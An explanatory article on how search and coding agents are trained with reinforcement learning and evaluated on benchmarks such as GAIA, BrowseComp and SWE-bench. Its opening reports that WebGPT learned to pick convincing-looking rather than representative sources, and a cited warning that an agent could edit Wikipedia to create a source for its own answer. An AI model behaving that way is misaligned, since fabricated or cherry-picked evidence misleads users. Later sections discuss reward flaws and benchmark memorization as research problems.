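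People judged WebGPT's answers by their references, so the reward encouraged the model to pick sources that looked convincing even if they did not reflect the evidence fairly. This flaw also matters for later search agents. Nakano and colleagues warned that an agent able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a source for its answer, and that RL would probably reinforce this behavior if the agent stumbled on it. WebGPT could not do this because its browser could only send searches and follow existing links.

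### Search-o1: retrieval inside a chain of reasoning

By January 2025, a prompt was enough to make a model search. *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model trained to reason at length before it answers. On hard science questions, the model wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on average, often where it lacked a fact.

Search-o1 supplies such facts by fixed rules, without training. The prompt tells the model to put a query between two special markers whenever it needs information. When the closing marker appears, the harness pauses the model, sends the query to Bing and fetches the top ten results. In a separate pass, the same model reads these pages along with its reasoning so far and condenses them into a short extract. The harness pastes the extract into the reasoning, and the model continues. In one example, the model has to count the carbon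 atoms in the product of a three-step reaction, and it looks up the structure of trans-cinnamaldehyde instead of guessing.

The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches once with the original question and puts the results in the prompt. On 198 PhD-level science questions, QwQ answered 58.1% correctly without searching and 58.6% with RAG. It reached 61.6% when it wrote its own queries and 63.6% when it also condensed the pages, though this last gain is only four more correct answers. The differences were larger on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages. The scores there were 25.4%, 34.2%, 43.0% and 45.2%, in the same order. On questions that need just one fact, the model's own queries were no better than RAG on average.

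Li and colleagues concluded that ordinary language models cannot use search effectively in complex reasoning, because Qwen2.5-32B, which was not trained for such reasoning, gained nothing from writing its own queries on the science questions. Their HotpotQA results limit that conclusion, since Qwen2.5-32B scored 44.6% there with its own queries, slightly more than QwQ.

### Search-R1: training only on the model's own words

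Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, kept nearly the same loop and trained the model inside it:

1. A short prompt gives the question and tells the model to reason, to put any query between search markers and to put its answer between answer markers.
2. The model writes until it completes a query or an answer.
3. After a query, the harness retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, adds them to the text and returns to step 2. If the model has written neither a query nor an answer, the harness adds a line telling it to think again.
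4. The rollout ends with an answer or when the agent reaches a limit on the number of actions.
5. The verifier gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise, and PPO or GRPO updates the weights.

The model gets no reward for searching, for a good query or for correct formatting, and it sees no examples of how to search. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also used GRPO, without demonstrations, to train a model to search.

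The resulting rollout mixes text from two sources, and the update has to keep them apart. The log-probability of a whole rollout, given the question, is

$$\log P(\tau) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{model}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{retrieved}} \log P_{\text{search}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The second sum describes the search engine. It doesn't depend on the weights $\theta$, so its gradient is zero and it should play no part in training.

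A training program, however, receives the rollout as one long string and can compute $\pi_\theta$ for every token in it. By default, it also treats the Wikipedia passages as the model's own actions. A success then makes the model more likely to generate those passages itself, and a failure makes it less likely to. Neither change helps an agent that always gets its passages from the search engine. Three passages are also usually much longer than the query that fetched them.

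Search-R1 therefore uses a mask, $I(y_t)$, which is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones. With PPO, training maximises the average over many rollouts of

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_t I(y_t)\, \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip removes any incentive to move that ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1. The retrieved passages stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to produce them. On seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it.

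Jin and colleagues compared Search-R1 with other methods on Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, using the same search engine and copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no search | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| Prompted, Search-o1 | 25.5 | 20.6 |
| Prompted, RAG | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| SFT | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| RL without search | 22.9 | 27.6 |
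| Search-R1, from the instruction-tuned model | 32.5 | 38.5 |
| Search-R1, from the base model | 30.3 | 43.1 |

The paper's headline gain for the larger model, 41% over RAG, compares models with different starting points. The best trained version started from the base model, while the prompted methods used the instruction-tuned model because the base model could not follow the instructions. If both start from the instruction-tuned model, the gain is 27%, from 30.4% to 38.5%. Exact matching also favours trained models, because they learn the expected form of an answer. But RL without search teaches that form too, and it reached only 27.6%.

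The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on questions from HotpotQA and one other dataset, but it also improved on the five datasets it had not trained on. On one of them, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the version trained from the base model scored 38.2%, compared with 23.5% for RAG. This is transfer to new questions in a familiar environment, since the search engine, the Wikipedia copy and the answer format stayed the same.

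Search-o1 does badly in this table, but its developers designed it for a much larger reasoning model. With QwQ-32B, it averages 45.5% on the six question sets that the two papers share, compared with 42.7% for the best 7-billion-parameter Search-R1. The comparison is rough because Search-o1 searched the live web. Still, training brought Search-R1 close to a prompted model more than four times its size.

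### OpenAI's deep research

In February 2025 OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT. The user asks a question, and after 5 to 30 minutes the agent returns a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes the model as a version of the then-unreleased o3 that the company trained with "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks". End-to-end here means that the reward depends on the finished result and the model determines every step toward it.

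OpenAI's *deep research system card* (2025) adds that the company created new browsing datasets to train the model. Through RL on these tasks, the model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files and run Python code. Some tasks had a known answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of grading criteria. A reasoning model graded the responses to both kinds. The rubrics extended RL to reports, which an exact-match verifier like Search-R1's cannot score.

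OpenAI tested deep research on GAIA, a set of 466 questions at three levels of difficulty that require browsing, tools and several steps of reasoning. It reported that the system answered 67.4% correctly in a single attempt and 72.6% when it took the consensus of 64 attempts. The previous best system on the public leaderboard scored 63.6%. Within days, Hugging Face published a prompted reproduction that used OpenAI's older model o1 and scored about 55% on GAIA's validation questions.

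GAIA scores should be treated with some caution because the answers are on the web. OpenAI found that the answers had leaked widely, and it blocked several sites during its test. In *SFR-DeepResearch*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) reran two open agents with such sites blocked. WebSailor's score fell from a reported 53.2% to 44.0%, and WebShaper's from a reported 53.3% to 48.5%. Other differences in set-up may explain part of these drops.

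OpenAI later published a harder test, BrowseComp. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), it has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check. The question writers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of deep research could not solve them. A simple question in this style asks for the architect of the longtime home of the novelist who wrote *The Catcher in the Rye*. Deep research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp.

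### Training the whole agent or starting from a better model

Two leaders of the project, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, explained their approach in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. At a previous company, Tobin had built agents as graphs, in which a human sets the order of steps and a language model makes some of the decisions. This quickly produced a prototype but failed in real use, because nobody could foresee every situation the agent would meet. The models were also making decisions they had not been trained to make. Tobin argued that "you get what you optimize for", so training directly for the desired outcome should work better than combining models trained for other purposes.

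Fulford thought a human-designed graph, rather than training, makes sense for a specific and predictable workflow. Tobin would put hard rules, such as never letting the agent touch a certain database, into ordinary code.

A better underlying model could explain some of deep research's performance. Fulford acknowledged that much of its analytical ability came from o3. The 12-point gap to Hugging Face's reproduction also reflects both the training and the difference between o3 and o1. OpenAI's launch results don't separate the two effects because they include no test of o3 with the same tools but without the browsing training.

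Nguyen and colleagues, at Salesforce, made that kind of comparison with open models. They noticed that two Qwen models reasoned well in their first turn but then repeated themselves or gave up early. Their harness therefore makes every turn look like the first by putting the question and all earlier tool results into a single message. It leaves out the model's earlier thoughts and has the model rewrite its notes when they grow too long. They then trained the models with RL in this harness. The table gives scores on FRAMES, whose questions combine facts from several sources, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert-level questions.

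| Set-up | Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | Qwen3-8B, HLE | QwQ-32B, FRAMES | QwQ-32B, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 52.5 | 8.8 | 58.0 | 12.3 |
| New harness | 58.8 | 9.9 | 68.0 | 13.9 |
| New harness and RL | 63.3 | 13.2 | 72.0 | 16.2 |

The new harness contributed more than RL on FRAMES for both models, while RL contributed more on HLE. The middle row shows that 10 of the 14 points QwQ-32B gained on FRAMES required no training. Without that row, a reader would credit training with the whole improvement.

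The choice of model made an even bigger difference. After RL, the agent built on QwQ-32B scored 52.4% on GAIA, while one built on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, scored 66.0%. Even before RL, gpt-oss-20b made far more tool calls than the Qwen models, which often tried to answer from memory. These results support the reply to Tobin on the size of the gap, but they don't refute the case for training, because RL improved both Qwen models in an unchanged harness.

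The Salesforce team also had to correct a bias in the RL update. A rollout with 50 steps normally contributes ten times as many terms to the update as one with 5 steps. In early runs, the long rollouts dominated, and the agent learned to repeat identical tool calls while its reward fell. The team divided each rollout's advantage by its number of steps, $T_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) \cdot T_i}$$

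With this change, the number of tool calls grew more slowly and performance improved.

### WebDancer: imitation first, then reinforcement

In *WebDancer*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained open models to search the live web and read pages. They needed thousands of hard questions, but BrowseComp and GAIA are too small for training, and older datasets are too easy. One of their methods makes simple questions harder. A language model picks a name in the question, searches for information about it and replaces the name with a description. For example, "J. D. Salinger" might become "the author of *The Catcher in the Rye*". The answer stays the same, but the agent has to identify the person first, and each further replacement adds a step.

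Stronger models attempted the questions, and the team kept only rollouts that were correct and passed several quality checks. The team first ran SFT on these rollouts, masking retrieved text as in Search-R1, then ran RL on questions that SFT had not used. During RL, it discarded every group in which all attempts succeeded or all failed, which also removed questions with wrong reference answers.

Wu and colleagues compared the trained agents with the same models prompted in the ReAct format. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GAIA from 18.4% to 31.0%, the same score as the prompted Qwen2.5-32B. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 31.0% to 40.7% and QwQ-32B's from 37.8% to 51.5%.

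QwQ-32B trained with RL but without prior SFT scored 5% on GAIA, even with three attempts per question. Search-R1 had worked without SFT, but it used one tool and answered much easier questions, so some early attempts presumably succeeded by chance. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, likewise describes SFT as a good way to teach the format of tool calls and basic patterns of reasoning.

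After SFT, the effect of RL depended on the model. With RL, the Qwen2.5 models became about as accurate in one attempt as they had been in three before it, which suggests that RL mostly made them more reliable at finding answers they could already find sometimes. QwQ-32B gained little accuracy from RL, though its answers became more consistent, so most of its improvement over prompting must have come from SFT.

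GAIA was hard to memorise. In a test, the WebDancer team trained a 7-billion-parameter model for ten passes over 69 successful rollouts from GAIA's development questions. The model still scored only 37.4% on the development set, perhaps because search results and pages on the live web keep changing. WebDancer also had clear limits on BrowseComp, where it answered 3.8% of questions in a single attempt. That was twice the 1.9% of GPT-4o with browsing, but far below deep research's score.

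### QUEST: 8,000 tasks of several types

Most open search agents were trained on questions with one short answer. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *QUEST* that this does not prepare them to write a report or support each claim with a source. Their training set has about 8,000 synthetic tasks of both kinds, made without human annotators.

To create a task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts from a trending search term, browses the web and organises what it finds into a rubric tree. The leaves of the tree are conditions that a program can check one at a time, such as whether a date is right or a cited page supports a claim. The branches combine the results into a score between 0 and 1, so a partly correct answer earns part of the reward. Reports have a similar tree, but a judge model compares each report with a reference report. Filtering left only 5,934 of the 17,000 tasks with checkable answers.

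The reward in RL combines this score, $s_{\text{rubric}}$, with the share of citations that support their claims, $s_{\text{fact}}$:

$$R = 0.75\, s_{\text{rubric}} + 0.25\, s_{\text{fact}}\, s_{\text{rubric}}$$

An answer that meets 60% of the rubric and has 80% valid citations receives a reward of $0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57$. Because both terms are multiplied by the rubric score, an answer that meets none of the rubric receives zero, even if all its citations are valid.

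QUEST has a stage before SFT called mid-training, in which the model practises condensing long search histories and extracting relevant facts from web pages. This stage used about 1.36 million examples, so the figure of 8,000 tasks understates the amount of training data. On the main model, with 35 billion parameters, the three stages had different effects:

- SFT improved most tests with checkable answers but made reports worse. It also hurt on BrowseComp-Plus, which allows only a search tool, because the model kept calling other tools it had used in training.
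- Mid-training before SFT improved results overall.
- RL greatly improved reports, at a small cost on GAIA and HLE.

Xie and colleagues also tested other open agents on types of tasks that the agents' developers had not targeted. QUEST-30B and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch started from the same Qwen model, so differences between them come from training and harness. OpenResearcher started from a different model of similar size. In WideSearch, agents collect large sets of facts. In Mind2Web 2, they must give a source for every claim, and in DeepResearch Bench, they write reports.

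| Agent | BrowseComp | GAIA | BrowseComp-Plus | WideSearch | Mind2Web 2 | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4 | 70.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 16.7 | 40.5 |
| OpenResearcher | 26.3 | 64.1 | 54.8 | 19.2 | 14.8 | 35.4 |
| QUEST-30B | 37.0 | 69.0 | 48.2 | 54.2 | 28.6 | 45.3 |

Each agent does best on the tasks that resemble its training. Tongyi DeepResearch trained on questions with single answers and leads on BrowseComp and GAIA. OpenResearcher leads on BrowseComp-Plus, which, like its training, runs offline. DR Tulu scored 45.5% on reports but only 1.6% on Mind2Web 2. All these tasks involve searching and reading, but skill at one type carried over poorly to the others. DeepSeek-V3.2 reports a related limit when RL was restricted to search and code.

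Xie and colleagues modelled QUEST's training tasks on two of the tests, taking the idea of the rubric tree from Mind2Web 2 and the four main criteria for reports from DeepResearch Bench. QUEST's broader results are therefore better evidence that an agent becomes good at the types of task its training includes, and they don't show that its training transfers better. However, QUEST-30B beats Tongyi DeepResearch, the teacher that generated its SFT rollouts, by 17 points on WideSearch.

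### BrowseComp scores in 2026

Xie and colleagues also compiled BrowseComp results for proprietary systems. The table adds the earlier figures for GPT-4o and WebDancer.

| Agent | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9 |
| WebDancer (QwQ-32B) | 3.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4 |
| QUEST-35B, condensing its context | 45.5 |
| OpenAI deep research | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 | 59.9 |
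| QUEST-35B, clearing its context | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.8 |

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, so the table's highest scores are below what the best models could reach by late 2026. The two QUEST-35B rows use the same weights but differ in what the harness does when the context fills up. In one, GPT-5-mini condenses the history into notes on what the agent has verified and what remains uncertain. In the other, the harness deletes the history and the agent starts again. The agent scored 19 points higher with deletion than with notes, perhaps because a fresh start frees it from a wrong lead.

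For reports, the team also asked four people to rank the output of four systems on 100 tasks, without telling them which system wrote which report. The team used the current versions of the commercial products, with OpenAI's running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's reports had the best average rank, 1.83, followed by Google's at 2.09, QUEST's at 2.29 and Tongyi DeepResearch's at 3.79. QUEST-35B had narrowly beaten the older version of OpenAI's deep research, 48.2 to 47.0, when the same benchmark was scored automatically.

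## Coding agents: from hand-built tools to models trained in their harness

Software repair suits reinforcement learning better than web research does, because a program's own tests can check the result. It is also the most visible example of work moving from the harness into the model's weights. In 2024, developers raised scores by building better tools around an unchanged model. By the end of 2025, a strong model could solve roughly three quarters of the standard test tasks with a harness of about 100 lines of code.

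### How SWE-bench tests a repair

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from GitHub, where users report bugs as "issues" and developers propose changes as "pull requests". One issue was that the login function in Django, a framework for building websites, queried the database even when it had received no username. The developers fixed this by adding two lines that end the function immediately if the username or password is missing.

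The agent receives the text of such an issue and the repository as it was before the fix. After it changes the code, two sets of hidden tests run. One set comes from the developers' pull request and includes at least one test that failed before their fix and passed after it. The other checks that the rest of the program still works. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the tests, then ran the tests to confirm that the fix made failing tests pass. This left 2,294 tasks. On average, the developers' fix changes 33 lines in a repository of 438,000 lines of code.

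The first models tested wrote each fix in a single answer, using files chosen by a keyword search, rather than working in a loop. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. The search was part of the problem, because in one setting it missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. But even when given the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%.

Most later work uses one of two subsets, SWE-bench Lite or SWE-bench Verified. Lite has 300 self-contained tasks, mainly bug fixes. Verified has 500 tasks that software engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024 to remove unclear issues and unfair tests.

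### SWE-agent: tools designed for a language model

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) noticed that language models worked badly in a plain Linux shell, the text interface where programmers type commands. Moving through folders one at a time takes many turns. A broad search can return pages of irrelevant lines, which a person could skim but a model has to process token by token. The usual editing commands print nothing, so the model can't see what it has changed.

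Their harness adds a few commands made for the model. Three are for searching file names, text in one file and text in a folder. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the harness returns none and suggests a narrower query. A viewer shows 100 numbered lines of a file at a time. The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A linter, which detects errors in code, checks each edit first, and the harness discards edits that would introduce a serious error. The harness keeps only the last five observations in the context in full.

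GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench using these tools and the ReAct format, in which the model writes a thought before each command. The team then kept the model fixed and tested changes to the interface on SWE-bench Lite.

| Interface for GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Search matches shown one at a time | 12.0 |
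| No linter | 15.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| Shell only, with a worked example | 11.0 |
| Shell only, no worked example | 7.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points comes from comparing SWE-agent, which had a worked example, with a shell agent that had none. The tools add 7 points when both agents have the example and 9 when neither does. A three-point difference on this test is only nine tasks, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

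The edit command mattered most. The linter helped because errors compound. An agent starting an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed attempt. Showing search matches one at a time, as editors for human programmers do, worked worse than having no search commands, because the agent stepped through every match until it used up its budget or context.

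### Agentless: a fixed pipeline

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether the model should choose its own steps at all. An agent can spend 30 or 40 turns on an issue, and they argued that one wrong step can mislead all the later ones. Their program sets the order in advance:

1. Locate. The model reads a list of all file and folder names and picks suspicious files, and a search by similarity of meaning adds candidates. For the top three files, the model looks at an outline of classes and functions, then at the code of the relevant ones, and marks the places to edit. It does this last step four times.
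2. Repair. For each of the four sets of places, the model writes ten patches.
3. Check. The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. The program runs the best of these and the repository's existing tests on all 40 patches, drops the patches that do worse, and submits the one that occurs most often among the rest.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per issue, compared with 18.3% at $2.53 for SWE-agent. No other open-source system solved more, but several commercial ones did, the best solving 43%.

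Agentless also wrote 40 patches per issue and chose among them, whereas SWE-agent submitted a single attempt, so this result doesn't show that a fixed order beats free choice. Agentless's selection was rough, because the model produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of those tests passed on the developers' own fix.

The pipeline's lead also depended on which harness it was compared with. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) collected results on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8% of tasks in Agentless but 53.0% in OpenHands, a harness that lets the model choose its steps.

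### SWE-RL: reward for resembling the true fix

Pipelines were also convenient for training. Testing a patch requires a working installation of the program and its dependencies, and in early 2025 such environments were scarce and slow to run. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, avoided the problem by never running the code during training. They collected millions of accepted pull requests from GitHub, excluding the repositories in SWE-bench, and selected bug fixes with a linked issue.

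The model receives the issue and the full text of the files the developers changed, plus some related files they left alone. (Without the extra files, models learned to edit everything in front of them.) It reasons and writes a patch, and the reward is

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ \text{sim}(\text{patch}, \text{true patch}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where sim is a measure of text similarity from Python's standard library, between 0 and 1. GRPO then compares 16 attempts at each issue.

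Under this reward, a correct repair scores low if it looks different from the developers' repair, while a near-copy with one comparison reversed scores close to 1 even though the bug remains. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may keep the model from exploring equally good alternatives. They also tried a stricter reward, 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Because real patches vary too much, it stayed near zero throughout training, and the model learned less. With partial credit, GRPO can learn from differences in score between attempts even when none of them is right.

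The trained model, built on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified in a simplified version of Agentless. For each issue, the model wrote 500 patches and 30 tests, and the harness used the tests to help pick one patch. With 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6%.

A separate comparison isolates the effect of training by giving each model the right files and a single attempt. The original Llama solved 5.4% of problems, a version trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) solved 29.6%, and the RL version solved 34.8%. Much of the improvement over the original model came from formatting, since it wrote a valid patch only 12.2% of the time and the trained models did so more than 95% of the time. The 5-point difference between SFT and RL is therefore a better measure of what RL added. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also separated finding the right files from writing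 the patch, and simplified the search to concentrate RL on the patch.

Wei and colleagues then tested all three models on tasks other than repair. HumanEval+ consists of short programming problems, BigCodeBench-Hard requires using software libraries, CRUXEval involves predicting the input or output of a piece of code, MATH consists of competition problems, and MMLU covers general knowledge.

| Test | Original Llama | SFT | RL |
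|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, instructions | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completion | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

RL on bug fixes damaged none of these skills and improved several, which is evidence of transfer, though weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary lists library use among the improvements, but those scores did not change. The gain of 10.5 points on MATH shrinks to 2.8 when the grader accepts another common way of marking the answer. Whether SFT helps or hurts overall also depends on how MATH is graded. SFT lowers the average over the five kinds of task from 63.2% to 61.8% with strict grading, but raises it from 64.7%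 to 65.4% with lenient grading. RL leads in both cases, at 68.5%.

### DeepSWE: reward for passing the tests

*DeepSWE* (2025), from Together AI and the Agentica team, trained an agent that runs code as it works, whereas the model in SWE-RL got no feedback from running its patches. Training started from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and used only RL. The agent had four tools: a command line, a search tool, a file editor and a command to submit. It trained on 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of ready-to-run repositories, for six days on 64 H100 processors.

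The reward was 1 if the submitted code passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. An agent may write a correct patch early and then keep editing random files until it runs out of steps or time. If the tests still pass, the reward reinforces those random edits too. The team therefore changed GRPO to exclude every rollout that hit a limit, so that only agents that submitted before then could earn a reward. Without this filter, reward collapsed earlier in training.

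In about 200 training steps, the agent's single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%. With 16 attempts per task, it solved 71.0% of the tasks at least once. Because a user needs a single patch, Together AI chose among the 16 using a trained judge model and tests that another model had written. The chosen patches solved 59% of the tasks. In another 12%, the agent had produced a correct patch, but this method chose an incorrect one.

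With a single attempt, DeepSWE thus matched the score that SWE-RL's model reached by choosing among 500 patches. The two started from different models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using tests rather than similarity as the reward. Devstral-Small, an open agent of similar size, scored higher in one attempt, at 46.6%.

The team also tried RL on models that had first imitated Claude's rollouts, but saw no improvement after 100 iterations. In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, by contrast, SFT before RL helped. SFT was at least less necessary in the team's case, because at a success rate of 23%, only about 12% of groups of eight attempts would fail entirely if all tasks were equally hard. Two other sets of training tasks gave little improvement, often because every attempt at a task failed.

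Together AI also describes habits the agent developed during training, such as looking for existing tests before submitting, and using about 2,000 tokens of reasoning to find a bug but 100 or 200 to run a script. The team picked these examples from its rollouts, so they don't show how often the agent behaved this way.

### mini-SWE-agent: one tool and 100 lines

In 2025 the SWE-agent team built a new program, mini-swe-agent, that leaves out nearly everything in the original. It has no search commands, file viewer or editor. The model writes a shell command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats. The agent is about 100 lines of Python, according to its documentation, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*.

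The developers reported that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified in this harness, and later that Gemini 3 Pro exceeded 74%. A year earlier, GPT-4 Turbo with only a shell had solved 11% of SWE-bench Lite. The developers attribute the improvement to companies now training their models for agentic coding, so that the harness no longer has to make up for missing skills. This is plausible, but the scores don't prove it, because the newer models are also better in general. A direct test would run one recent model with and without the old tools.

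SWE-bench also uses the small harness to compare models. For its "bash only" ranking, it runs every model in the harness with the same prompt, so differences in score come from the models. Version 1 of the harness extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in format for tool calls, and the team warns that results from the two are not necessarily comparable. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in early 2026 that because every model gets the same prompt, the ranking doesn't measure the quality of each company's own harness.

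The quality of the harness probably still matters. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved the harness and environments behind *SWE-bench Verified*, its page of independent test results, and raised the token limits. Scores rose significantly, but because all three changed together, the harness's share of the gain is unknown.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in 2026

By late 2026 SWE-bench Verified could no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI labels it "flawed". OpenAI, which had commissioned it, stopped reporting scores in February and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

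OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. Some tests required details that were not in the issue. For one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Other tests covered functions or bugs that the description left out. A model that solved everything except the flawed tasks would score about 84%, close to where progress had stalled.

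The second problem was contamination: the test tasks or their solutions were in the training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models about each task over up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce details of some fixes. Given a fragment of the Django issue about missing usernames, GPT-5.2 wrote the developers' two added lines exactly, though it put them slightly too early in the function. Memorization helps most on the flawed tasks, since a model that has memorized the real fix can also supply the unstated name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

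OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. Its evidence shows that models were exposed, but not how much this raised their scores. The benchmark is still useful for small open models that score 20% to 50%, especially for comparing the same model before and after training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, as OpenAI noted when it audited this benchmark too. The audit found that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken, The Decoder reported, and OpenAI had no replacement to recommend. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test expected two. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must pass at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps from memory or because some of the tests are too lax. These problems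 distort rankings of different companies' models more than comparisons of one model before and after training, such as Surge AI's report of a gain on SWE-Bench Pro after training on synthetic tool tasks.

Some evaluators have moved to a benchmark from the start-up Datacurve, also called DeepSWE but unrelated to the trained model. According to VentureBeat, it has 113 tasks from 91 repositories in five programming languages, and GPT-5.5 led at launch with 70%. Epoch AI reports that people wrote the tasks from scratch and that the tests check what the program does, not how the author wrote it. Both features address the faults of Verified. By October 2026, LLM Reference, which compiles published scores, listed entries of 77% and 78%, so this benchmark may not stay useful for long either.

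### When one company trains the model and builds the harness

While mini-SWE-agent was shrinking the harness, commercial products tied model and harness together. OpenAI makes both the GPT models and Codex, and Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code. Such a company can run RL inside the harness its customers will use, so the model trains with the same tools and messages it will later work with. Companies disclose little about this training, but some of the fit between model and harness is visible in the tools. Epoch AI gives models one editing tool in Anthropic's style and another in OpenAI's, to match the two leading coding models. For newer OpenAI models, it had to add safeguards to keep its own tools from conflicting with those native to Codex.

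Open projects show the practice more clearly. DeepSWE was trained and tested in the R2E-Gym harness. Together AI compares it with other models that ran in OpenHands or SWE-agent, so the comparison ranks combinations of model and harness.

Evidence on what such a model loses in another harness is modest. Anthropic reported about 70% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Sonnet 4 in its own unpublished harness, 5 points more than the model scored in mini-SWE-agent. This gap is at best an upper estimate of any advantage from training, since Anthropic's harness may have been better for every model. After SFT, the search agent QUEST kept calling tools from its training that the test did not offer, which is one way a loss can arise. The medical study by Wang and colleagues used only open-weight models, so it can't be used to determine whether the companies' own models do best in the companies' harnesses.

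Comparisons in a shared harness have the opposite weakness, because a model trained in that harness or a similar one starts with an advantage. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) therefore tested 13 combinations of model and harness, using both commercial harnesses and a shared open one. Its 20 tasks are whole projects, such as reproducing a software library, and no combination solved 30% of them in a single attempt. Some developers choose a competitor's harness. Moonshot tested its Kimi K3.1 Pro on Datacurve's benchmark in Claude Code, although the benchmark's standard harness is mini-SWE-agent.

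### Training in more than one harness

A model that trains in several harnesses should depend less on any one of them. Training this way is hard, partly for the technical reason that harnesses such as Claude Code were made for use rather than training. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent project on command-line agents, explains the problems this causes.

Because the RL update depends on token probabilities, the trainer needs the exact tokens that the model produced. A harness typically stores the model's messages as text and rebuilds the whole conversation before every turn. If $a$ is the sequence of tokens the model wrote, the trainer receives

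$$a' = \text{enc}(\text{dec}(a))$$

where dec turns tokens into text and enc turns text back into tokens. Often $a' \neq a$, because several token sequences can spell the same text. The harness may also drop earlier reasoning or change the spaces in a tool call. Training then adjusts the weights for a history that the model never had, and over dozens of turns the discrepancies accumulate.

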